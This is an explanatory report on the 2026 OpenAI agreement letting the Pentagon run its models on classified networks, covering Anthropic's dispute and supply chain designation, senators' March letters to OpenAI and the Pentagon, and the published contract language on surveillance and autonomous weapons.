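# The 2026 OpenAI–Pentagon agreement and the questions lawmakers asked about it

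## How the agreement came about

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, agreed to let the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) run its artificial intelligence models on classified computer networks. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War. OpenAI announced the agreement a few hours after President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the models of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Anthropic had refused to drop two restrictions on what the military could do with its model, Claude. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had kept the same two restrictions and added a third. Many people, including some OpenAI staff, doubted this, and in March senators began to ask whether the deal permits the surveillance of Americans or weapons that act without human control.

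The quarrel behind the deal had been building since the previous autumn, and the contracts behind the quarrel date from the summer before that.

### The 2025 contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each contract but had not promised to spend that much. The companies were to build prototypes of "agentic" systems, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for uses ranging from office work to intelligence and combat.

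Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version made for national security customers. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. Claude reached the military through a partnership with the data company Palantir, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI had held back from classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready, as it later wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

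A classified network carries secret government information. The government keeps it apart from the public internet, and only people with a security clearance and a reason to see the material may use it. On its ordinary service, an AI company can look for forbidden requests, block them, and eventually close the customer's account, but inside a classified network it may see nothing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov did contain a monitoring tool that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not stop anything.

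The remaining limits were the way Anthropic had trained the model and the customer's promise to follow the usage policy, which lists things that users agree not to do with a product. The policy for Pentagon work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. So when the Pentagon asked companies to give up their usage policies, it was asking them to give up the only restriction they could still set out in writing.

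### "Any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for offering commercial models to its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic, the first company to receive the request, to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then made this position a rule for all AI service contracts. His memorandum of 9 January 2026, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), orders officials to add standard "any lawful use" language to any such contract within 180 days, which gave them until early July. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Later documents and statements vary the phrase ("all lawful uses", "all lawful purposes"), but they all mean that the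 military may use a model in any way the law allows, with no additional limits from the vendor.

The instruction is one sentence in a six-page memo about speed. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force, with the newest models deployed to the military within 30 days of their public release and available to three million civilian and military personnel at every level of classification. One of the memo's seven lead projects would develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and judging the result. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means whether a model does what its makers and users intend. These priorities help explain why the Pentagon saw a supplier's list of forbidden uses as another obstacle.

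### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. From 4 December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language about the two restrictions with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job and that a mistake could be grave. His argument for the surveillance limit was partly about reliability too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would leave much of the concern unresolved. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon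 deal* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Anthropic worried in particular about commercially acquired data, such as the phone locations that agencies can buy from brokers without a warrant. According to that report, Anthropic's insistence on this point was one of the main obstacles to an agreement.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say at all. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the account of Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and who would never hold a veto over it. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, a legal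 label that shuts a company out of defense procurement as a security threat. Alternatively, Hegseth said, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, and take Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later remarked, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

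Amodei responded publicly on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to particular operations. But he said it "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social that told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then issued a public directive to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

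Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different statutes. It has so far won one case and lost the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026). On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation made under the other statute by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.

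A federal judge overturned the ban in August, but the label survives under the second statute. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still open on 20 November, and Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expected the court to grant it. Even a complete victory would not put Claude back on the Pentagon's networks. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its vendors, and MeriTalk reported Michael as saying that the department had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June.

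### Friday, 27 February: the deal

While the talks with Anthropic were failing, the Pentagon and OpenAI began working on an alternative, Axios reported in *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. Earlier that week, Altman had publicly backed Anthropic's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On Friday afternoon, just after Trump's post, Altman told an all-hands meeting of OpenAI's staff that an agreement was taking shape. The account of the meeting comes from Goldman, who spoke to someone present and saw a summary. Altman said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", the company's name for a model's trained behavior and the filters and monitoring around it. If a model refused a task, he said, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where, and it would keep them in the cloud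 (in data centers) and off "edge" systems such as drones and aircraft. Altman said the government was also willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract.

OpenAI's leaders told staff at the meeting that surveillance abroad had been the hardest part of the decision. They worried that AI-driven surveillance threatened democracy, but seemed to accept that governments spy on foreign adversaries and that national security officers cannot do their jobs without it. One of OpenAI's two national security leads, Sasha Baker or Katrina Mulligan, also explained Anthropic's falling-out with the Pentagon, saying that Amodei had offended the department's leadership, partly through blog posts that "the department got upset about". This account is secondhand and comes from a competitor, but it is close to what Lin concluded six months later from the government's own files, which was that officials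 had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

A few hours after the meeting, Altman announced the deal on X. He wrote that the Pentagon had shown "a deep respect for safety" and that OpenAI was asking it to offer the same terms to every AI company.

Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, gave the government's account on X, saying that OpenAI and xAI, which had earlier signed its own deal for classified systems, had both accepted a compromise that cited certain existing laws and added agreed safety mechanisms. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes him as saying this was the same compromise "that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". OpenAI wrote the next day that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach this deal. If the terms were the same, either Anthropic turned down adequate protection or OpenAI accepted less than it said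 it had. Neither offer was public in full that weekend, so nobody outside the talks could tell which was true.

### Saturday and Sunday: the explanation and the reaction

On Saturday, 28 February, OpenAI published a post with an excerpt from the contract. The post listed three red lines: OpenAI's models would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. To enforce these limits, OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of the safety stack, involve staff with security clearances in the deployment, and rely on the contract's terms and existing law. The company claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

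OpenAI gave two reasons for signing. It said that the US military needs strong AI models as potential adversaries adopt them, and that it wanted to ease the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. OpenAI had also asked the government to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic, and said it opposed the supply chain label.

That night Altman and colleagues took questions on X. Altman conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good", but defended the haste as an attempt at de-escalation. Mulligan explained the terms more precisely than the post had. She said OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" language and in return had required the Pentagon to name in the contract the laws that bind it on surveillance and autonomy. Anthropic, by contrast, had relied mainly on usage policies, she said, because its classified deployments ran with some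 of the usual safeguards reduced or removed. Lin's findings about Claude Gov partly support her account, though they concern what Anthropic could monitor and enforce more than how it had trained the model.

Mulligan said, when asked about commercial data, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", but added that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance as a condition of use. The lack of protection against such purchases had reportedly troubled Anthropic, and it became the center of the criticism.

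Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside OpenAI. Kahn reported that Leo Gao, who works on alignment at the company, accused it on X of agreeing to "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to suggest further limits. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted the personal opinion that the deal had not been "worth it", which drew nearly half a million views, according to Nolan in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026). Many OpenAI employees had already signed an open letter that week supporting Anthropic's refusal. Another employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned. On 13 March, employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

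Critics started a campaign to persuade people to leave ChatGPT for Claude, and Claude rose to the top of the free-app chart in Apple's App Store for the first time. Kahn called this "some evidence" that the campaign was working, but download rankings don't show how many people gave up ChatGPT. In San Francisco, people covered the sidewalk outside OpenAI's offices with hostile chalk graffiti and left mostly praise outside Anthropic's.

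Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, criticized OpenAI, telling Nolan that the AI companies could have resisted the Pentagon on the public's behalf if they had stood together. Instead, he said, they let the administration play them off against one another. Altman's reply to such criticism was, in effect, that the fight with the government was the larger danger, since it might end with the government nationalizing an AI company or forcing one to hand over its technology.

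### Monday and Tuesday: the amendment

By Monday, 2 March, OpenAI was changing the agreement. Axios, citing sources familiar with the agreement, reported that Altman had gone back to Michael to rework it. In a message to employees that he also posted on X, Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to get the deal out on Friday. He said OpenAI had been trying to avoid a much worse outcome, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy."

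The two sides had agreed on new language about the surveillance of Americans, which now mentioned commercially acquired data. Two days earlier, Mulligan had said that OpenAI could offer no protection on that subject. OpenAI added the new text to the top of its Saturday post. It also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement and would need a new one to do so. A working group of AI companies, cloud providers and Pentagon officials was to discuss privacy and national security from then on.

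OpenAI presented the new wording as an addition to its agreement. Axios, which had seen the text, reported that the parties had agreed to it but not formally signed it. A Pentagon official told Axios that the change proved the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". But the speed of the change could also suggest that the Pentagon was ready to give OpenAI in writing, over a weekend, something close to what it had spent three months arguing about with Anthropic. How close the two were depends on the wording and on what Anthropic had asked for.

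The first outside reactions on Tuesday, 3 March, were mixed. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, welcomed the surveillance language as a significant improvement but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons, Nolan reported. Some OpenAI staff and independent analysts wanted more than excerpts, and asked for independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned employees. OpenAI had said that government rules kept it from publishing the full text because the contract covers a classified system.

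Altman had hoped for de-escalation, and on Monday night he was still pressing the Pentagon to offer Anthropic the same terms. The Pentagon had not yet sent Anthropic formal notice of the supply chain label. But Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and the Pentagon sent the notice the next day.

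## What lawmakers asked in March 2026

By the end of March, eight senators, all Democrats, had written to OpenAI about the agreement. They had to work from the excerpts on the company's website because neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had released the whole contract. One of the eight, Mark Kelly of Arizona, had also questioned Altman in person.

### Altman's meeting in Washington

About two weeks after announcing the deal, Altman met a handful of members of Congress in Washington. CNBC first reported the meeting, which Inside Telecom's *Sam Altman Meets D.C. Lawmakers to Defend OpenAI’s Pentagon Partnership* dates to 12 March. The Inside Telecom article says the lawmakers pressed Altman on surveillance and AI's possible role in the kill chain. The only lawmaker it names is Kelly, a Navy combat veteran who sits on the Armed Services Committee. "There's got to be guardrails in place," Kelly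 said afterwards, adding that lawmakers had to keep the Constitution in mind and make sure "that we comply with it". Altman told CNBC that he thought it very important to support the US government and the democratic process.

These remarks list the subjects discussed but reveal almost nothing about what was said. Because the meeting was private, the public knows only what the participants chose to repeat. A public hearing would have produced a transcript, and a witness who lied to the committee would have risked prosecution. Altman may have described unpublished parts of the contract or promised how OpenAI would respond to misuse, but nothing on the record shows that he did. Thirteen days later, Kelly signed a letter asking OpenAI, among other things, whether its contract required a human to supervise autonomous strikes. This suggests that either Altman had not settled the point in the meeting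 or Kelly wanted the answer in writing.

### Wyden's letter about purchased data

The first letter came before the meeting. Ron Wyden of Oregon is the top Democrat on the Finance Committee and a longtime member of the Intelligence Committee. Within days of the ban on Anthropic, he promised to "pull out all the stops" against it and to seek bipartisan support for a bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate’s Wyden Pledges Battle Over Pentagon Ban on Anthropic* (2026).

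On Wednesday, 4 March, Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. He asked whether their agreements with American or foreign governments prohibited each use on a list he gave them, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Major AI Companies About Federal Contracts After Pentagon Bans Anthropic*. Bang and Gallagher reported in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* that his main concern was the analysis of commercial data such as phone locations and web browsing.

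Apps and advertising networks record where phones go and which pages people visit, and brokers repackage the records for sale. Agencies buy the records without a warrant because they regard them as "publicly available information", according to a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that Bang and Gallagher cite. Wyden's letter listed the Internal Revenue Service, the FBI and Customs and Border Protection among the agencies that had bought phone locations, browsing records or both.

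Wyden's concern was the addition of AI to an existing practice. A single location record reveals little, and until recently an agency needed many analysts to combine millions of them into something useful. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told Bang and Gallagher that AI has removed this limit. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University added that language models can infer things the records don't contain, such as a person's personality or likely politics. Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon’s Fight With Anthropic* quotes a statement in which Wyden described AI turning scattered data into "highly revealing profiles of Americans".

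Defenders of government purchases of data say they can help the government track foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals. Government task forces have warned for decades that US intelligence would fall behind if it ignored open sources. Critics object that the same purchases also collect data on Americans who are not suspected of wrongdoing.

The disagreement in the Anthropic talks had become narrow. Anthropic had agreed to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the *New York Times* reported. It balked only at surveillance using bulk commercial data, which the law hardly regulates.

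Wyden raised the same concern, writing that the dispute seemed to be about practices that "may be technically legal" but violate privacy or threaten human rights. A company cannot address this concern by promising to obey the law, because the question is whether its contract forbids anything the law allows. OpenAI could at least cite the amendment mentioning commercially acquired data, which it had announced two days earlier.

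### Warren's two letters

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, a member of the Armed Services Committee, wrote to both sides of the deal on 23 March, giving Altman and Hegseth until 6 April to reply (Warren, 2026). Her office called the inquiry an "investigation" in its announcement, *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (2026).

Warren told Altman that he appeared to have rushed into an agreement that gave officials "free rein" to spy on Americans or build autonomous weapons. She argued that the Pentagon could use the models as it liked as long as it could make a plausible case that its conduct was not unlawful. She also did not trust the people who would make that case. Hegseth had cut the offices that work to prevent civilian deaths. President Trump had told senior officers that fighting the "enemy from within" would be a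 big thing for them, and had talked publicly about using the National Guard to seize ballot boxes. Because her objection was partly to the contract and partly to the administration, a reader who trusts the administration more could accept her points about the wording and still worry less.

Warren wrote in her letter that "nothing in this agreement" stops the Pentagon from using OpenAI's tools in weapons that threaten civilians. Nobody could know that from excerpts, and she conceded that nobody could assess the safeguards without seeing the full contract. She relied on outside critics for her reading of the published clauses, including the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

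She sent Hegseth five groups of questions. In the two about Anthropic, she asked what less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered before applying the supply chain label and what evidence supported the label. She also asked whether the military had used Claude in its strikes on Iran the day after Hegseth announced the label, and whether anyone had drafted plans to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company. The other three groups covered autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and the negotiations with the two companies.

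Warren wrote to both OpenAI and the Pentagon, so she could compare their answers wherever she asked both the same question. This was useful because each knew things the other did not, and each had its own reasons to describe the deal favorably.

### The letters from six senators

Two days later, on 25 March, Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine of Virginia, Chris Coons of Delaware, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, and Kelly sent letters to six companies. Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, a post held by its senior minority-party member. Gillibrand, Kaine, Kelly and Slotkin sit on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the top Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's budget. According to *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the letters went to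 OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft AI.

Warner, Gillibrand and colleagues (2026) asked Altman nine questions and gave him nine days, until 3 April, to answer. Their tone was friendlier to the companies than Warren's. The six lawmakers described themselves as some of the strongest supporters in Congress of bringing new technology into national security, and they called the rapid adoption of commercial AI a legitimate objective. They saw the "any lawful use" standard partly as a Pentagon imposition on the companies, because it exposed them to "unacceptable reputational risk and legal uncertainty".

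Their reason was that a promise to act lawfully is only as good as the process that decides what is lawful, which is probably the best short argument against the standard. If lawyers are excluded, the commander or the secretary decides. Warner and colleagues pointed to recent military strikes in Latin America, where they said the Pentagon had routinely sidelined its military attorneys. They also noted that Hegseth's January strategy left out AI governance, meaning the testing, documentation and legal review that earlier government guidance had treated as central.

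In the last of the nine questions, the senators asked whether the company's usage policy gave it "special capabilities" to second-guess or impede military decisions. The Pentagon had made this complaint about Anthropic, and the senators were now putting it to Anthropic's competitors as a question. A company that answered no would undercut the claim that a usage policy makes a supplier dangerous, but it would also be admitting that its policy could not stop the military from doing anything. Judge Lin's findings about Claude suggest that Anthropic's policy could not stop the military either.

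### The questions by subject

The senators had divided up the ground unevenly, probably without coordinating. The table groups their main questions, leaving out those about Anthropic's designation.

| Subject | What the senators asked | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The signed text | Warren asked Altman for the signed agreement and every addendum or modification. She asked Hegseth for the full terms offered to OpenAI and to Anthropic. | The contract, its amendments and the drafts |
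| Surveillance | Office of Senator Ron Wyden: do contracts forbid listed uses, such as analyzing purchased data? Warren: which laws would permit domestic surveillance, and does searching incidentally collected data count as "deliberate"? Does the Pentagon buy bulk data and analyze it with AI? Warner and colleagues: what enforceable terms prevent unlawful bulk surveillance? | Contract definitions, purchase records, logs of searches |
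| Weapons | Warren, to Hegseth: will the Pentagon change Directive 3000.09, and does it use AI to select targets? Warner and colleagues: must a human supervise autonomous strikes, and has anyone trained or tested the models for such work? | Contract terms, test results, targeting procedures and records |
| What the company can see | Warren: what do cleared staff see of the queries, data and outputs? Warner and colleagues: can they warn executives who lack clearances? | System designs, access logs, testimony from cleared staff |
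| What it would do about a breach | Warren: how would OpenAI detect one, would it cut off access, and can it block a use beforehand? Warner and colleagues: when would it go along with unlawful use? | Suspension and termination clauses, records of past incidents |
| Whether it would tell Congress | Warner and colleagues: when would the company report misuse, and does the contract restrict it from doing so? | Confidentiality clauses, written company procedures |

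Of the three inquiries, only Warren's asked for the contract itself. An excerpt can leave out the definitions, the remedies, and any clause saying which terms prevail in a conflict. Her request for a "signed" contract also mattered because the amendment was still unsigned when OpenAI announced it. The Intercept (2026) was blunter about the lack of evidence in early March, telling readers not to "expect any proof" of what OpenAI claimed for its deal. The request to Hegseth for both companies' terms would also have helped check the statement by Jeremy Lewin of the State Department that OpenAI had accepted the same compromise Anthropic rejected. Comparing the two drafts would probably show whether he was right, which a summary from either side could not do.

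Warner and colleagues asked about protections against bulk surveillance "in violation of the law". A company whose contract contains little more than a promise that the Pentagon will obey the law could truthfully answer yes, and purchases of Americans' location data could continue. Wyden ruled out that answer by asking about uses that may be legal.

Warren asked OpenAI whether the word "deliberate" in the amended contract refers to collecting Americans' messages or to searching them later. Suppose an agency intercepts a foreign official's emails and, without targeting an American who wrote to that official, obtains the American's messages too. This is called incidental collection. If an analyst searches the stored messages for the American's name months later, the search is deliberate even though the collection was not, in the ordinary sense. Warren also asked whether the contract defines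 an "AI system", since the military often runs a model inside larger software, as it ran Claude through Palantir. If the term covers only OpenAI's own product, the restriction might not cover a model built into another company's surveillance tool.

OpenAI had said that the agreement did not cover the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies, and Warren asked whether the company planned to add them. When Warner and colleagues asked which models the Pentagon had received, they explicitly included "Combat Support Agencies", a category that covers the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Warren also asked about immigration enforcement, including intelligence shared with the Department of Homeland Security. It is not obvious that a limit on the Pentagon's use of a model would also apply to another department's use of the model's output.

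Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon buys bulk data, whether it analyzes such data with AI, and whether it uses AI to choose which Americans to watch. She put these factual questions to him because no contract can show what the Pentagon does with data, and OpenAI may not know. Purchase orders and search logs would be good evidence, and stronger than an official's general assurance, particularly one that uses a term like "surveillance" without defining it.

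Much of Warren's letter to Altman is about autonomous weapons, but none of her nine numbered requests to him mentions weapons, and her questions about the red lines cover them only by implication. She instead asked Hegseth whether he planned to change Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and how the department decides what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgment. The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, so a safeguard that depends on it could weaken even if OpenAI's contract stayed the same. She also asked how the military checks the accuracy of targeting information that AI produces. A human who approves each strike provides little protection without an independent way to check the target.

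Warner and colleagues asked the companies whether the contract required a human "on the loop" for autonomous "kinetic" operations, meaning physical attacks. This is an undemanding test, because in military usage a person *on* the loop watches the system and can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it first, as a person *in* the loop must. A contract could meet the senators' standard and still allow a weapon to choose and strike targets by itself under supervision. Their question about training and testing may be more productive, because the companies hold those records and can share them without describing any military operation.

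The remaining subjects depend heavily on what OpenAI can observe. The company had claimed that running its models in the cloud would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. Warren asked what its cleared staff could see in an environment of "strict compartmentalization", since an engineer who keeps the system running might never see a prompt. Warner and colleagues noted that if a cleared engineer did find misuse, the details would probably be classified, and the engineer could not lawfully describe them to an uncleared executive. The people with the authority to stop the work might therefore be unable to learn why they should. OpenAI could answer by describing an internal channel that cleared staff and cleared executives share, and the senators asked for documents to support any such claim.

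Warner and colleagues asked when a company would "acquiesce to any unlawful uses". The question was unlikely to produce a useful answer, because any company would say "never", and Altman had already said that he would rather go to jail than follow an unconstitutional order, according to Inside Telecom. Warren more usefully asked how OpenAI would establish that a breach had occurred and whether it would then revoke the Pentagon's access. She also asked whether OpenAI's safety researchers must be involved before a use or might hear of it only afterwards. Even a clear contractual right to cut off access would leave some doubt about whether OpenAI would use it, since the Pentagon had just punished one supplier for insisting on limits and OpenAI could expect similar treatment if it did.

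Only Warner and colleagues asked about reporting to Congress. Their one question was whether a contract term restricted companies from notifying lawmakers, which can be answered by reading the contract. The issue may matter more than a single question suggests, because journalists are unlikely to discover misuse on a classified network, and the people affected will not know they have grounds to sue. The intelligence and armed services committees are among the few outsiders who can lawfully see the evidence.

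### What a letter can compel

OpenAI and Hegseth could ignore all three inquiries without breaking any law. The deadlines of 3 and 6 April were requests, and Warren's "investigation" gave her no new powers. Such letters exert pressure through publicity and through what the senator might do later, such as questioning an official at a hearing, delaying a nomination or writing a restriction into the annual defense bill. Senators on the committees that oversee the Pentagon have more of this leverage. Companies that want government contracts and friendly legislation often reply, but they decide how much to say.

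A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In the Senate, committees rather than individual members can issue one, and each committee's rules determine whether that takes a vote or the chair's decision. A person who defies a valid subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt of Congress, though the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order compliance, but the statute that allows this largely exempts executive officials acting in their official capacity. A subpoena would therefore have been a stronger tool against OpenAI than against Hegseth.

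Secrecy complicates either route, because a subpoena does not declassify anything and OpenAI could not give classified annexes to staff who lacked clearances. The senators had partly allowed for this. Warner and colleagues offered to receive details about models and networks by classified courier, and Warren asked Hegseth to keep his answers unclassified as far as practical.

The larger obstacle was political, because Republicans held the Senate majority and chaired its committees, and none of them signed any of the March letters. In late February, the advocacy group Common Cause (2026) had published an appeal asking Congress to summon Hegseth and request documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies, including OpenAI. Axios reported in *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) that the appeal went to the chairs and senior Democrats of the intelligence and armed services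 committees in both chambers. Of those recipients, the chairs were the ones who could have turned such a request into an order.

The Republican case for the deal came from the administration, which argued, as Hegseth had to Amodei, that no supplier should hold a veto over the military. This is a serious objection to at least one of Warren's requests. She asked whether OpenAI's safety team could prevent a military use that it believed crossed a red line. If it could, the company would hold such a veto. Warner and colleagues accepted part of the argument, writing that the ultimate responsibility for binding rules on military AI "rests with Congress". Unlike the administration, they thought it reasonable for companies to set their own limits until Congress acts.

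Republican interest in questioning Altman was more visible by June, when he returned to Washington and, according to Hoodline's *Sam Altman Blitzes D.C. as Trump World Scrambles Over New AI Rules* (2026), both parties wanted direct answers from him. By then the subject was broader AI policy, with the defense contract in the background. The March letters had led to little public disclosure about the contract itself. In a July follow-up letter to the Pentagon, Warren (2026) complained that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". The excerpts on OpenAI's website therefore remained the main text that the company and its critics could argue over.

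## What the published contract language allows

Only eight sentences of the contract are public. OpenAI published six on 28 February 2026 and two on 2 March. They are evidence of what the Pentagon is allowed to do with the models, but not of how it uses them. Unpublished clauses could change their meaning, so any reading is provisional.

OpenAI states its red lines without conditions: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. None of the eight sentences repeats them in that form. The contract's clauses on these subjects all carry conditions, most of which refer to a law or to the Pentagon's own policy. How much the contract restricts the Pentagon therefore depends mostly on those laws and policies.

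### The basic permission

The opening sentence of the published language lets the Pentagon use the AI system "for all lawful purposes". That use must be "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols".

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines this sentence phrase by phrase and finds almost nothing in it that limits the Pentagon. "Consistent with applicable law" repeats "lawful", and "operational requirements" are whatever the Pentagon's operations require. The paper also argues that no well-established safety protocols exist yet and that the military could write its own. That slightly overstates the case, since the Pentagon already has rules on weapons testing and legal review, though it wrote those itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom the paper quotes,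 summarized the February text as requiring only that the Pentagon follow the law and follow its own policies, which it can change whenever it wants.

OpenAI answered that existing laws "heavily restrict" domestic surveillance by the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon had made clear in the talks that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, found this hard to reconcile with the Anthropic dispute. He reasoned that if the Pentagon thought all such surveillance was illegal, it would have lost nothing by accepting Anthropic's ban, yet it refused to accept it. He inferred that the government regards some mass domestic surveillance as lawful.

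His inference isn't conclusive, because the Pentagon also objected on principle to a supplier setting any limits. The two sides may also have meant different things by "domestic mass surveillance". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the phrase is not a standard term in American law, and none of the eight sentences contains it.

### What the cited laws restrict

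The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", which often means the government needs a warrant. For decades, courts held that this protection doesn't cover records people hand over to a company, a rule called the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for a wireless carrier's records of a phone's location over a long period. It made a much larger exception in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, four months after the OpenAI deal. Police in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google disclose which phones were within 150 meters of a credit union around the time of a robbery. The Court held six to three that obtaining even two hours of a person's location data is a search, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

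In both cases the government had demanded the data. Neither ruling settled whether it may buy the same data from a broker without a warrant, as *Surveillance for Sale* notes in Criminal Legal News. *End-Running Warrants*, an earlier article in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, found that such purchases break no statute and that agencies do not read *Carpenter* as covering them. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) think *Chatrie* should end the agencies' argument, since the Court held that people do not give up their privacy just by using their phones. But they expect the government to look for other distinctions. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, has claimed that the Fourth Amendment does not apply if the records carry an advertising ID instead of a phone number. Even if the government lost on every point, the purchases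 would not be banned outright, because a search is constitutional if it is "reasonable", as Lawfare pointed out.

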